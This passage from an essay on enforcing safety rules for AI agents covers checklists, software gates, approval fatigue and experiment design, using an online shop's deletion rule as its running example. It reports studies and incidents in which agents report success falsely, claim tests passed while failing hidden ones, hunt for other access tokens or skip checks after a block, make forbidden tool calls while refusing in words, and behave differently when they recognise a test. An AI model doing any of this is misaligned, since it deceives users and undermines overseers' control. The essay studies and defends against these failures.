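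An agent can also tick an item it never completed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on a benchmark that compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

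The agents failed 1,730 of these tasks. In 616 of the failures (36 percent, or about 6 percent of all runs), the agent's last message said it had succeeded. In another 753, the agent said it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a human, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

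A program sorted the messages by looking for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been". People who checked 200 of the messages agreed with the program's labels 91.5 percent of the time. But an agent that changes the wrong booking and accurately reports the change could get the same label as one that reports a change it never made. The 36 percent may therefore include honest reports of mistaken work.

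In a second benchmark, agents used simulated apps for shopping, payments and music, and recorded success or failure in a database field. Agents recorded success in 76 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. In the typical false success, the agent looked up plenty of information and then reported a change it hadn't made, whereas the pilots had answered without looking.

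In telecom support, false success made up only 3 percent of failures. The simulated customer there could check the state of the device, and so was more likely to object to a false claim. This fits the idea behind challenge-and-response, but Advani warns that telecom was the only setting where the customer could check, and that it may differ from the others in other ways.

### Giving a second model the checklist

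Many developers have another model grade an agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good result. Advani tested whether this catches false success by giving judging models the full record of a run, with or without an instruction to verify five criteria for completion. Each score below is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing would score 0.5.

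| Judging model | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The checklist made almost no difference. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help much either, and the best score with it was 0.63. Judges seemed to rely on the agent's confident closing message. The best single score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed that message.

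The records did contain usable signs of failure, since a simple classifier trained on their wording scored about 0.83 on new tasks. But the judges could only read the records and could not query the database. They were like a second pilot who hears the answer "fifteen, fifteen, green light" but cannot see the flaps.

Advani reports that judges also failed on the app benchmark, but that comparison is much less informative because it paired false successes with failures the agent had admitted. A perfect judge would rate both as incomplete and score 0.5, the same as guessing.

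These results concern judges that use a checklist after the work is done, so they don't show whether an agent would make fewer false claims if it had to complete a checklist itself. They do suggest that adding criteria to a rubric is a poor substitute for letting the checker inspect the result.

### A checklist for deleting data

For the online shop, the most dangerous moment comes just before the agent deletes rows from a database without a backup. A checklist for that moment could look like this:

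> DELETE CHECK: Complete this before any command that deletes rows from `shop_live` or `billing_archive`. After any interruption, start again at step 1.
>
> 1. DATABASE: Run `SELECT current_database();` on the connection you will use for the deletion. Paste the result.
> 2. ROWS: Count the rows that match the exact conditions of the deletion. Paste the query and the count.
> 3. COPY: Export those rows to a file. Paste the file name and its row count, which must equal the count in step 2.
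> 4. APPROVAL: Show the user the command, the database and the row count. Quote the reply that approves them. Without one, stop.
> 5. REPEAT: Run steps 1 and 2 again. If either result has changed, go back to step 1.
> 6. RESULT: After the deletion, count the matching rows again and paste the count. Then write "Delete check complete".

The list begins with the item that could do the most damage if wrong. An agent connected to the wrong database could get everything else right and still delete the only copy of the shop's orders. Item 5 repeats the killer items because the user may take hours to reply, and new orders can arrive in the meantime. The instruction to start again after an interruption covers cases like Spanair 5022, whose crew went through its preparations twice.

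Each item requires a result that the agent has to obtain during this check. An agent can answer yes to "Have you checked the database?" without checking, and it can easily recite even a specific answer if that answer is always the same. It can't know in advance that 14 rows match. Item 6 addresses false reports of success, because a count of zero is better evidence of a deletion than the agent's statement that it deleted the rows. The count still doesn't prove that the agent chose the right conditions, so the user sees the command first.

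The checklist has only six items. It applies to only two databases so that the user gets few enough requests to read each one. Nobody has tested this list, so a team should try it first on a copy of the data, including some runs in which the agent starts connected to the wrong database.

An agent could still make up a result instead of running the query. But the harness logs every tool call, so a program can compare each pasted number with the log. It could block the deletion until the numbers match.

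## Forcing functions: making the unsafe action impossible

A forcing function is a design feature that makes an unsafe action impossible until a condition is met. For example, a program that blocks a deletion until the numbers match works even if the agent never starts the checklist. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who popularised the term in the 1980s, described several forms. An interlock makes people follow a safe order, as when a microwave oven won't run until the door is closed. A lock-in keeps people from stopping too early, as when a word processor won't close until the user chooses whether to save their work. A lockout keeps people away from a danger, like the ground-level barrier in some stairwells that stops people fleeing a fire from continuing down into the basement.

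Agents can have interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts. A database tool that blocks a deletion until a matching export exists is an interlock, and a harness that keeps a session open until the tests have run is a lock-in. A database account that can read `shop_live` but not delete from it is a lockout. A gate, which is software outside the model that blocks a forbidden tool call or request, is a forcing function for agents.

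### Removing a hazard before guarding it

Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard first, then guard against it, then warn about it, an order they call the hierarchy of hazard control. For the online shop, the hazard is that `shop_live` and `billing_archive` have no backup. With an hourly backup, the shop would lose up to an hour of orders to a wrong deletion instead of all of them. A gate could guard against the remaining loss, and DATA would warn about it. Rewording DATA therefore comes last.

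Hospitals did much the same with concentrated potassium chloride. Patients often need small amounts of it, but an undiluted injection can stop the heart, and the vials look like those of harmless salt solution. In 1991, after 40 to 50 deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration required distinctive packaging. Relias Media's *Keep close tabs on your KCl*, written after that rule, still puts the toll at five to ten American patients a year. A nurse who is sure the vial contains salt water can easily miss a warning on it.

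The alternative is to take the vials off the wards. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, quotes the Harvard School of Public Health, which describes this as "a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible". In July 2002 a British safety agency told hospitals to restrict the concentrate. *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (Lankshear, Sheldon and Lowson, 2005) reports an inspection of 207 clinical areas in 20 randomly selected hospital trusts. Only five areas held stock without authorisation. Record-keeping, which still relied on staff doing it correctly, had errors in 20 areas.

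Only 30 percent of the junior doctors interviewed knew about the alert, compared with 78 percent of the nurses. The lockout protected patients from the other doctors too, because a doctor can't pick up a vial that isn't there. (The inspectors checked storage and did not count deaths, so their results don't show how many lives this saved.)

A lockout has limits even here, because hospitals can't remove the concentrate entirely. Some procedures need it, and Hansard (2004), the record of the British parliament, gives cardiac bypass surgery as an example. A lockout also covers only the hazards its designers anticipated. ISMP Canada's *Change Management in Response to Preventable Tragedies* (2019) reports the death of a child after someone flushed an intravenous line with a different concentrate, potassium phosphate.

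### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to usual practice or a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the stop blocked orders for the combination unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

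Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 hard stops (57 percent), compared with 20 of 148 alerts under usual practice (14 percent). At the usual-practice rate, about 85 more orders in the hard-stop group would have gone through. But the hard stop also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. Although none of them was harmed, the university's review board ended the trial after about six months. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

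The trial measured only orders, so it doesn't show whether 85 abandoned orders were worth four delays, which depends on how many of those patients would have bled. It also counted every repeated order as a failure, although some patients need both drugs. About 300 a year still received them at the university's hospitals, where a pharmacist now phones the prescriber instead. Locking away undiluted potassium chloride causes little disruption because an ordinary ward rarely needs it, but a block on two drugs that some patients need together must allow quick exceptions.

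### Which rules can software enforce?

The claim that safety-critical rules belong in software rather than prose rests on four assumptions. The first is that agents break written rules too often for prose to be enough where harm is irreversible. The second is that a program can recognise a breach from the information it has. The third is that the agent has no other way to reach the same result. The fourth is that blocking some legitimate work does less harm than the prevented breaches would.

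There is good evidence for the assumption about broken rules, and even a very obedient agent may not be obedient enough. If an agent asks before 99.9 percent of deletions, there is a 63 percent chance that it will fail to ask at least once in 1,000 deletions. Written instructions do affect behavior, though. Yan cites a finding that deleting one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1 percent.

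Recognising a breach is harder, which is why so few of the CLAUDE.md rules that Yan studied had a matching built-in control. Many of the others name a command or file that a permission setting could block, but the setting can't express the rest of the rule. For example, it can block `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, but can't allow it "only when cutting a release". It also can't check whether a computer's outgoing network traffic consists only of calls to a language model.

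An author can't tell from a rule's wording whether a control enforces it. A language model, which overcounted matches, found a matching control for 23 percent of rules starting with "never", 19 percent of those with "do not" and 7 percent of those with "must". Yan calls the rules file a "write-only channel" because the author gets no sign of whether anything will enforce a rule, and suggests that agent software mark unenforced rules as advisory.

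Agents also find ways around a blocked action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. A gate on the result is harder to avoid than a gate on one command. If the shop blocks the word `DELETE` in shell commands, the agent can still use a Python script to delete rows, but if its account lacks permission to delete, neither method works.

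### Compiling a rules file into checks

If no built-in control can enforce a rule, a team may still be able to write its own program to do so. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to turn the rules in a file into such programs. A rule against a command becomes a wrapper that intercepts the command and returns an error naming the rule and the permitted alternative. A rule about coding style becomes a search of the code's structure, and a rule about which parts of a program may depend on each other becomes a check of its imports. When a rule calls for judgement, a language model reviews the change and can only warn.

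Sharma tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks in 12 Python projects. Agents that had only the rules in context produced a final patch with no violations in 67.0 percent of tasks. Agents that also got feedback from the checks did so in 88.3 percent. A third group, which got feedback from a language model that had read the rules, did so in only 50.3 percent.

The comparison is biased towards the checks, because the same programs gave the agent feedback for up to five rounds and then graded it. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code, about one in six was a false alarm. The projects' own tests are a fairer measure, and on those tests the checks did no harm overall. Agents fixed 57.3 percent of the bugs with the checks and 53.0 percent without them.

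ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. The rule "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers everywhere, even if its author meant it for only one folder. Sharma argues that such false alarms lead developers to write more precise rules. That may work when a developer is there to see the error, but an agent working alone has to find another route or stop. The command wrapper is also fairly easy to avoid, because it catches programs called by name but not by full path. Sharma intends it for well-meaning agents that make mistakes, not as a security barrier.

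### One rules file and one gate

In October 2026 the independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri ran the experiment reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on up to 20 small web applications with their permission prompts switched off. They were given either no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the run, and scored the work with tests the agents couldn't see.

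Three of the agents also did tasks with a built-in temptation. In one kind, a service refused a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have worked. In others, a powerful access token was in a file the agent didn't need, a planted instruction told the agent to send its own token to another address, or a file recommended an invented software package. Dhuri could put a gate between the agent and the service in all but the package tasks. The gate compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones without using a model.

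Agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode runs. They made 11 forbidden requests in total, and the gate blocked all of them. Seven came from a single run in which the agent kept trying after each refusal.

An error in Dhuri's script left out the main comparison. The plan was to run agents with and without the rules file, both behind the gate and without it, but the script ran them only behind the gate. Nobody knows how often these agents' forbidden requests would have reached the service without the gate, or whether the rules file would have made a difference. No forbidden request got past the gate, which is unsurprising because a filter blocks whatever is on its list. Agents with the neutral file did run without a gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

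The rules file may have changed OpenCode's behaviour, though there were too few runs to be confident. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt.

The file's clearest effect was harmful. Codex CLI passed 99.0 percent of the hidden tests without a rules file, 100 percent with the neutral one, and 67.7 percent with the rules. The file told agents to require an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for any operation a client might retry, such as a payment. It also told them to do exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI required the key in places where the task hadn't mentioned one, and the hidden tests never sent it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that it had finished and that every test passed. The tests it had written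 did pass, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones.

The other three agents followed the task and changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri concludes that a rules file is advice, because its effect depends on which agent reads it. But enforcing the rule in software wouldn't have solved this problem, because a gate that rejected every such operation without a key would have imposed Codex CLI's interpretation on all four agents. Software fixes the meaning of a rule, but whoever writes the rule still has to choose the right meaning.

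### Approving without reading

If a program can detect a risky action but can't determine whether it is allowed, it can stop and ask a person. Claude Code used to do this by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93 percent of these requests. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful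 than they would be at work.

If the same people rejected 3 percent of harmless commands and 13.6 percent of dangerous ones, their approval would tell us very little. It would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by

$$\frac{1 - 0.136}{1 - 0.03} \approx 0.89$$

so a command that a person had approved would be almost as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody had checked.

Claude Code's users do reject other requests, including 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and concern what the user wants done, which may be why people read them.

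Anthropic has since made a second model the default reviewer on most of its plans. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

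Such a reviewer can apply rules that no fixed list could express, but it makes a dangerous action less likely rather than impossible. At its false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, 55 percent of 200-call sessions would contain at least one wrong block if errors were independent. Anthropic lets the agent look for a safer way after a block and hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row. For high-stakes changes to production systems, it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

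### Sorting rules

A gate suits a rule if a program can recognise every breach and exceptions are rare. A confirmation suits a rule if a program can recognise the action, only a person knows whether it is allowed, and the question comes up rarely enough that the person will read it. Other rules have to stay in prose. The rules below are based on examples from Yan, except the last, which Sharma found in the instructions for Microsoft's code editor.

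| Rule | Where it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never run `npm publish` | Gate | A permission setting can block the exact command |
| Do not use `eval()` | Gate | A program that scans code can find the call |
| The backend never writes to `portfolio.locked_amount` | Gate | The database itself can refuse the write |
| Delete the team only after all members have shut down | Gate | A script can check, if the system reports who is still running |
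| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | Confirmation | Only a person knows whether a release is due |
| Commit and push only when asked | Confirmation for the push, prose for the commit | A local commit is easy to undo, and a prompt for each one would soon go unread |
| Never log passwords or a customer's location | Prose, plus a scanner | A scanner can find known passwords but not every description of a place |
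| Do not use another component's storage keys to change it | Prose, plus a warning | A reviewer has to understand what the code is for |

By Yan's standard, only the rules against running `npm publish` and about committing and pushing have a built-in control. The other rules marked for a gate need a check where the information is, such as in the database.

DATA needs a permission gate, a user confirmation and a written rule. The agent's own account should have no permission to delete from `shop_live` or `billing_archive`. A separate tool can carry out deletions, but only after it has exported the rows and the user has approved the exact command and row count. These approval requests should be rare and look different from a request to run the tests. The written rule is still useful because it lets the agent know about the approval step and ask early. If the agent first learns of the step from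 an error message five minutes before a deadline, it has a reason to look for a way around the gate.

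## How to measure whether a warning changes what an agent does

A team that rewords DATA, pins it or adds a reminder will want to know whether its agent now asks before deleting rows. Research on people gives two reasons not to rely on the easiest test, which is to ask the agent whether it would.

People overestimate how well they will behave. In research published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would do various socially desirable things. They said they would more often than a control group actually did. People who had made a prediction then tended to live up to it, so asking the question changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

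Researchers can avoid both problems by hiding a warning inside another task, a method called incidental exposure. Vance, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Using Measures of Risk Perception to Predict Information Security Behavior*, told 62 students that their job was to sort web pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. The students used their own laptops, had ten seconds per picture and could earn extra course credit for doing well. Now and then a browser security warning appeared, and obeying it counted as a wrong answer.

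The students ignored 73 percent of the warnings. At least a week earlier, they had filled in a survey on how dangerous they thought malicious software was, but their answers didn't predict who would ignore the warnings. Some answers did predict how they behaved after a fake hacker took over the screen with a countdown and the words "Say goodbye to your computer".

Stated intentions may still be good enough for comparing two warnings. *Do intentions indicate actual behaviour?* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) compared responses to real and imagined storms and found no significant difference in the effect of a warning's wording. Other evidence is less consistent. In most earlier surveys about imagined storms, people said they would respond more to a warning that described the likely damage. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (2020), by the same researchers,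 randomly assigned users of a Swiss weather app to warnings of real windstorms with or without such a description, and found no difference in response. Even in the real storms, users reported their own responses. A team that runs an agent can instead check what the agent did in its log of every tool call.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how far an agent's words and actions can diverge. Six models worked in simulated jobs in fields such as finance and law, where users tried to get data the agent wasn't allowed to access. One program checked the tool calls for forbidden requests, and another searched the agent's final message for a refusal.

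When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79 percent) it had already made a forbidden tool call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7 percent of its refusals. Even when the prompt told agents to verify that every action was authorised, all six models sometimes refused in words after making a forbidden call.

Some of these agents may have looked at the records, realised they were confidential and declined to pass them on, which is better than leaking them. But an agent that deletes the shop's orders and then says it won't delete them has not protected anything, so an experiment on DATA should score the tool call rather than the message.

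Counting forbidden calls can also mislead, because an agent that makes no tool calls can't make a forbidden one. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to become safer when the prompt encouraged tool use, as the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21 to 50 percent. But the share of runs without any tool call also rose, from 7 to 35 percent. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14 to 22 percent.

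Cartagena and Teixeira similarly attribute much of Claude's good score to avoiding tools, since it made no tool call in 74 percent of runs with the neutral prompt. I think that goes too far, because every request was for forbidden data, so making no call may have been the right response. To find out whether Claude avoids tools in general, they would have had to report how often it also made no call when the request was legitimate.

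### Four versions of the rules file

For the online shop, the experiment needs a copy of the databases and a set of ordinary tickets, some of which involve deleting rows from `shop_live`. A program reads the log and sorts the runs by outcome: the agent asked before deleting, deleted without asking, or never reached a deletion. The team should report the last group separately, because otherwise a model that often gives up will look careful.

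The agent then does each ticket with one of four versions of its rules file.

| Version | Text about deletions | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Shows how often the agent asks by default |
| Plain rule | DATA as an ordinary line | Shows what the rule adds |
| Salient rule | DATA under the heading "IMPORTANT", with a closing reminder | Shows what the emphasis adds |
| Neutral text | A note on the shop's opening hours, equally long and under the same heading | Shows whether any emphatic text has an effect |

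A version without the rule is easy to forget because every real session includes the rule, but it shows how often the agent asks before deleting by default. If the agent already does so 95 percent of the time, no wording can raise that by more than 5 points. Experiments on people include such a control for the same reason. *Incidental Exposure to Rotating Warnings on Alcoholic Beverage Labels*, for example, compared several labelling schemes with no warning at all. The neutral text helps show whether a gain from the salient rule comes from its content. It may not, since dummy Latin was enough to make models follow an instruction more often in one of the wording experiments.

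### Varying several things at once

The effect of emphasizing a rule may depend on where the rule is, how it is worded, how many other rules surround it and how much text is in the context. A heading might make no difference in a short session but help a lot at 300,000 tokens. An experiment that varies only one feature at a time would miss this. A thesis on product labels, *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, varied several features and measured what people did.

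Suppose the team tests the plain and salient rules in three positions, with 0, 20 or 80 other rules, and at three context lengths. That makes $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$ combinations, but the team doesn't need a large sample for each one. If it assigns 2,700 runs at random, each combination gets about 50 runs, but each position gets about 900, which is enough to estimate the average effect of position fairly precisely. Finding out whether emphasis works better in long contexts takes more runs because it means comparing smaller groups.

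The other rules also make the file longer. To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of length, the team can pad the shorter files with neutral text until all the files are the same length.

Each style of wording needs several paraphrases, whereas Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence per style. With five direct orders and five conditionals, the team can see whether the orders work better as a group or whether one unusual sentence accounts for the difference.

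### Tickets where the agent shouldn't ask

Some tickets must include deletions that need no permission, such as clearing rows from `shop_test`. Like the lures in vigilance experiments, these deletions should resemble the dangerous ones closely enough that the agent sometimes asks for permission it doesn't need.

*Mind the GAP* reports that an instruction to verify authorisation raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31 to 73 percent. The instruction may also have made GPT-5.2 refuse work that it should have done. The experiment included permitted requests, but Cartagena and Teixeira report only how often agents made forbidden calls while handling them, so the results don't show whether this happened.

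*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated support agents that were allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system had verified the customer. One small open-weight model, Ministral 3 8B, changed an address without verification in 1.3 percent of 960 conversations. But it also refused half of the customers whom the system had verified, and in 20 percent of those conversations it told the customer that it had made the change when it hadn't.

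### Why a reminder may only make an agent more cautious

Basta and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models can tell a correction from an attempt to mislead them. A model answered a question, and then a simulated user told it to change its answer. The user was wrong if the model had answered correctly, and right if it hadn't. Giving in to a correct user counted as a hit, and giving in to a wrong one counted as a false alarm.

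Some conversations also had one of two instructions in the system prompt. One was a plain warning, "Be careful not to simply agree with the user." The other told the model to re-check its answer and change it only for an argument or fact that held up. The table shows how these instructions affected GPT-6 Luna when users claimed authority, for instance by saying they were licensed professionals.

| Instruction | Gave in to a correct user | Gave in to a wrong user | $d'$ | $c$ |
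|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 6.7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Plain warning | 49% | 4.0% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
| Re-check first | 32% | 0.7% | 1.86 | 1.40 |

Someone who looked only at the wrong users would conclude that re-checking cut the model's errors by nine tenths. It also halved the number of times the model accepted a valid correction. The criterion rose sharply, while any change in sensitivity was too small to detect. (A "yes" here means giving in, so more caution raises $c$. For DATA, a "yes" means asking, so more caution lowers it.)

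We should expect this from the plain warning, because it contains no information about which users are right and can only make the model harder to persuade in general. To improve recognition, an instruction has to help the agent tell the cases apart, as DATA does by naming the databases.

The estimate of sensitivity after re-checking is fragile because the model gave in to a wrong user in only one of 150 conversations. By the same formula, $d'$ would have been 2.25 if it had never given in and 1.66 if it had given in twice. The correct and wrong users also argued about different questions, because a model can't be both right and wrong about the same one, and those questions may differ in difficulty.

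Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose sensitivity seemed to improve with re-checking. Without instructions, it gave in to nearly everyone, whether they were right or wrong, and $d'$ is almost impossible to estimate when the rate of giving in is that close to the ceiling. Part of the gain may come simply from moving away from the ceiling.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's team tries the plain and salient rules on 200 dangerous and 200 harmless deletions each, with these invented results.

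| | Asked before a dangerous deletion | Asked before a harmless deletion | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 140 of 200 (70%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 2.17 | +0.56 |
| Salient rule | 180 of 200 (90%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 2.12 | −0.22 |

For the plain rule, $z(0.70) = 0.52$ and $z(0.05) = -1.64$, and their difference is $d' = 2.17$. Compliance rose by 20 points with the salient rule, but the agent got no better at recognising dangerous deletions.

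To find out how certain that is, the team needs the standard error of $d'$. If the runs are independent, with $n$ dangerous and $m$ harmless deletions, it is approximately

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{m\,\varphi(z(F))^2}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The curve is low far from its centre, so rates close to 0 or 1 give imprecise estimates. The formula gives 0.18 for the plain rule and 0.16 for the salient one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.24, and the standard error for $c$ is half that.

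The change in $d'$ is therefore −0.05, with a 95 percent interval from −0.51 to +0.42. The change in $c$ is −0.78, with a 95 percent interval from −1.01 to −0.55. The agent has clearly become more willing to ask. Its recognition may also have become slightly better or worse.

Making the agent more willing to ask can still be worthwhile. If 20 of the next 1,000 deletions are dangerous, the salient rule would lead the agent to ask about 18 of them instead of 14, and about 196 harmless ones instead of 49. Saving four tables may well justify 147 extra questions about harmless deletions, provided that the person answering keeps reading the questions.

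### Many runs of few tickets

The calculation assumed 200 independent dangerous deletions. A team is more likely to write 20 tickets and run each one ten times. Runs of the same ticket tend to turn out alike, so the tenth run adds much less information than a new ticket would.

If each ticket has $k$ runs and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval for the change in $d'$ widens to between −1.13 and +1.04, which is too wide to show whether $d'$ rose or fell. The interval for $c$, from −1.32 to −0.24, still excludes zero.

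A team usually doesn't know the correlation, but it can use a bootstrap. Basta and colleagues drew questions at random with replacement, kept every conversation about each question they drew, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. The shop's team can do the same with tickets, and should also draw paraphrases this way if it wants to generalise beyond the sentences it tested. Testing both rules on the same tickets also helps, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

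Cartagena and Teixeira used a cruder check. They ran everything three times, and 16 of their 18 comparisons between prompts were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When they kept only one run of each, 13 were still significant.

### Violations that hardly ever happen

If an agent breaks a rule in none of 15 runs, that is weak evidence of safety. An agent with a true violation rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent runs without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate at which this still happens 5 percent of the time is

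$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

so the agent might be breaking the rule almost one time in five. (A two-sided interval, like the one behind the 11.6 percent quoted earlier for 0 out of 30, puts the limit at 22 percent.) For larger samples the limit is close to $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a single violation.

Five of the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested as support agents never changed an email address without verification in 960 conversations each. If the conversations were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on each model's failure rate would be 0.3 percent. But the conversations came from only 30 scenarios, all built from one template. If the scenario entirely determined what a model did, there would be only 30 independent observations and the limit would be 9.5 percent. The right limit is probably between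 the two, and neither applies to other kinds of requests.

Comparing two warnings takes even more runs. A team needs about 4,700 independent runs with each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new wording cuts the violation rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. Most teams can't afford that for every change. They can make violations more common by adding deadlines or longer contexts, or save money by starting each run just before the deletion. The resulting rates no longer apply to ordinary work, but a wording that makes no difference under those conditions is unlikely to be worth testing with 9,400 more runs.

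### Can a formatting rule stand in for a safety rule?

Many of the experiments on wording and memory used rules about code comments or bullet points. These rules are convenient because a program can check them, breaking them does no harm, and they apply many times in every session. A few hundred runs are enough to detect effects that would take thousands with a rule against deletions.

Results from one task may not transfer to another. When answering questions under pressure, Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in at least 96 percent of conversations, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in more than half. Yet as support agents, neither model ever changed an email address without verification, even though most of the kinds of pressure were the same. The support agents had an explicit policy, which the question-answering models lacked, and this may explain part of the difference.

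Safety training may explain more of this behavior, since it can make an agent careful with customer data regardless of its instructions. In Chen's compaction experiment, agents that lost a general safety norm from their context still mostly followed it, which is consistent with this explanation.

A formatting rule is therefore best for screening. A team could try twenty wordings of a code-comment rule, then test the best two or three on real deletions in a copy of the database. The team should also test one of the worst wordings on deletions. If it does just as well as the best ones, the code-comment test isn't measuring anything useful for DATA.

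### When the agent recognises the test

The Batman experiment worked because the students thought it was about the pictures. An agent that recognises a test may follow a rule more carefully than usual, or it may treat the situation as a game. Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved worse in safety tests than in real use, so a team can't assume that tests overstate how well its agent behaves.

*Mind the GAP* found that agents behaved much the same with and without monitoring, but they couldn't see the monitoring. The result therefore doesn't show whether they would react to monitoring they could see.

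To make a test less obvious, the team can copy real tickets, use realistic names and data, and make the deletion a minor part of a longer job. It can also run some tickets with a giveaway, such as a customer called Test User, and compare the results. If the salient rule improves compliance over the plain one by the same amount with and without the giveaway, the comparison is probably sound even if the compliance rates themselves are too high or too low.

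A conspicuous warning about deletions, followed by a ticket that calls for a deletion, may make the agent suspect that it is being tested. The salient rule would then be more effective in the experiment than in daily work. The team can look for this by counting how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test under each version of the rule, though an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

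A gate lets a team check the result in real use. If the agent's account can't delete rows from `shop_live`, the team can randomly give half of its live sessions the plain rule and half the salient one, then count attempted deletions in the log without putting the data at risk. Knowing that a gate exists could change what an agent tries. Cartagena and Teixeira found no significant difference in forbidden attempts between runs with and without blocking, but their agents learned of the block only when they ran into it, and the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points.

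## Which explanations fail for language models

An experiment can show that a new wording of DATA works without showing why. A team that can't test every idea needs explanations to decide which ideas to try first. Most of the available explanations come from research on people.

### The argument by analogy

Borrowing a remedy from human factors usually relies on an argument like this:

1. People ignore warnings because of some cause C.
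2. Agents ignore rules in a similar way.
3. So agents ignore rules because of C.
4. So the remedy for C will work on agents.

The first step can get the explanation of human behavior wrong. Psychologists long attributed the vigilance decrement to falling sensitivity, but recent experiments mostly point to more cautious responding and lapses of attention.

The second step depends on how closely one compares the behaviour. The description "get worse over time" fits both night guards and language models, but guards decline mostly within half an hour, while models differ widely in how much text they process before they decline.

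The third step is the weakest, because different causes can have the same effect. Similar behaviour is good evidence for C only if it would be unlikely without C. If an agent would skip a rule 80 percent of the time with C and 60 percent of the time without it, seeing it skip the rule multiplies the odds of C by only 1.33.

The fourth step can fail even if the third is right. A new employee and an agent may both take "production" to mean only the live website. A company can catch the employee's mistake by having a colleague read the same rule, but a second copy of the agent will probably misread it too.

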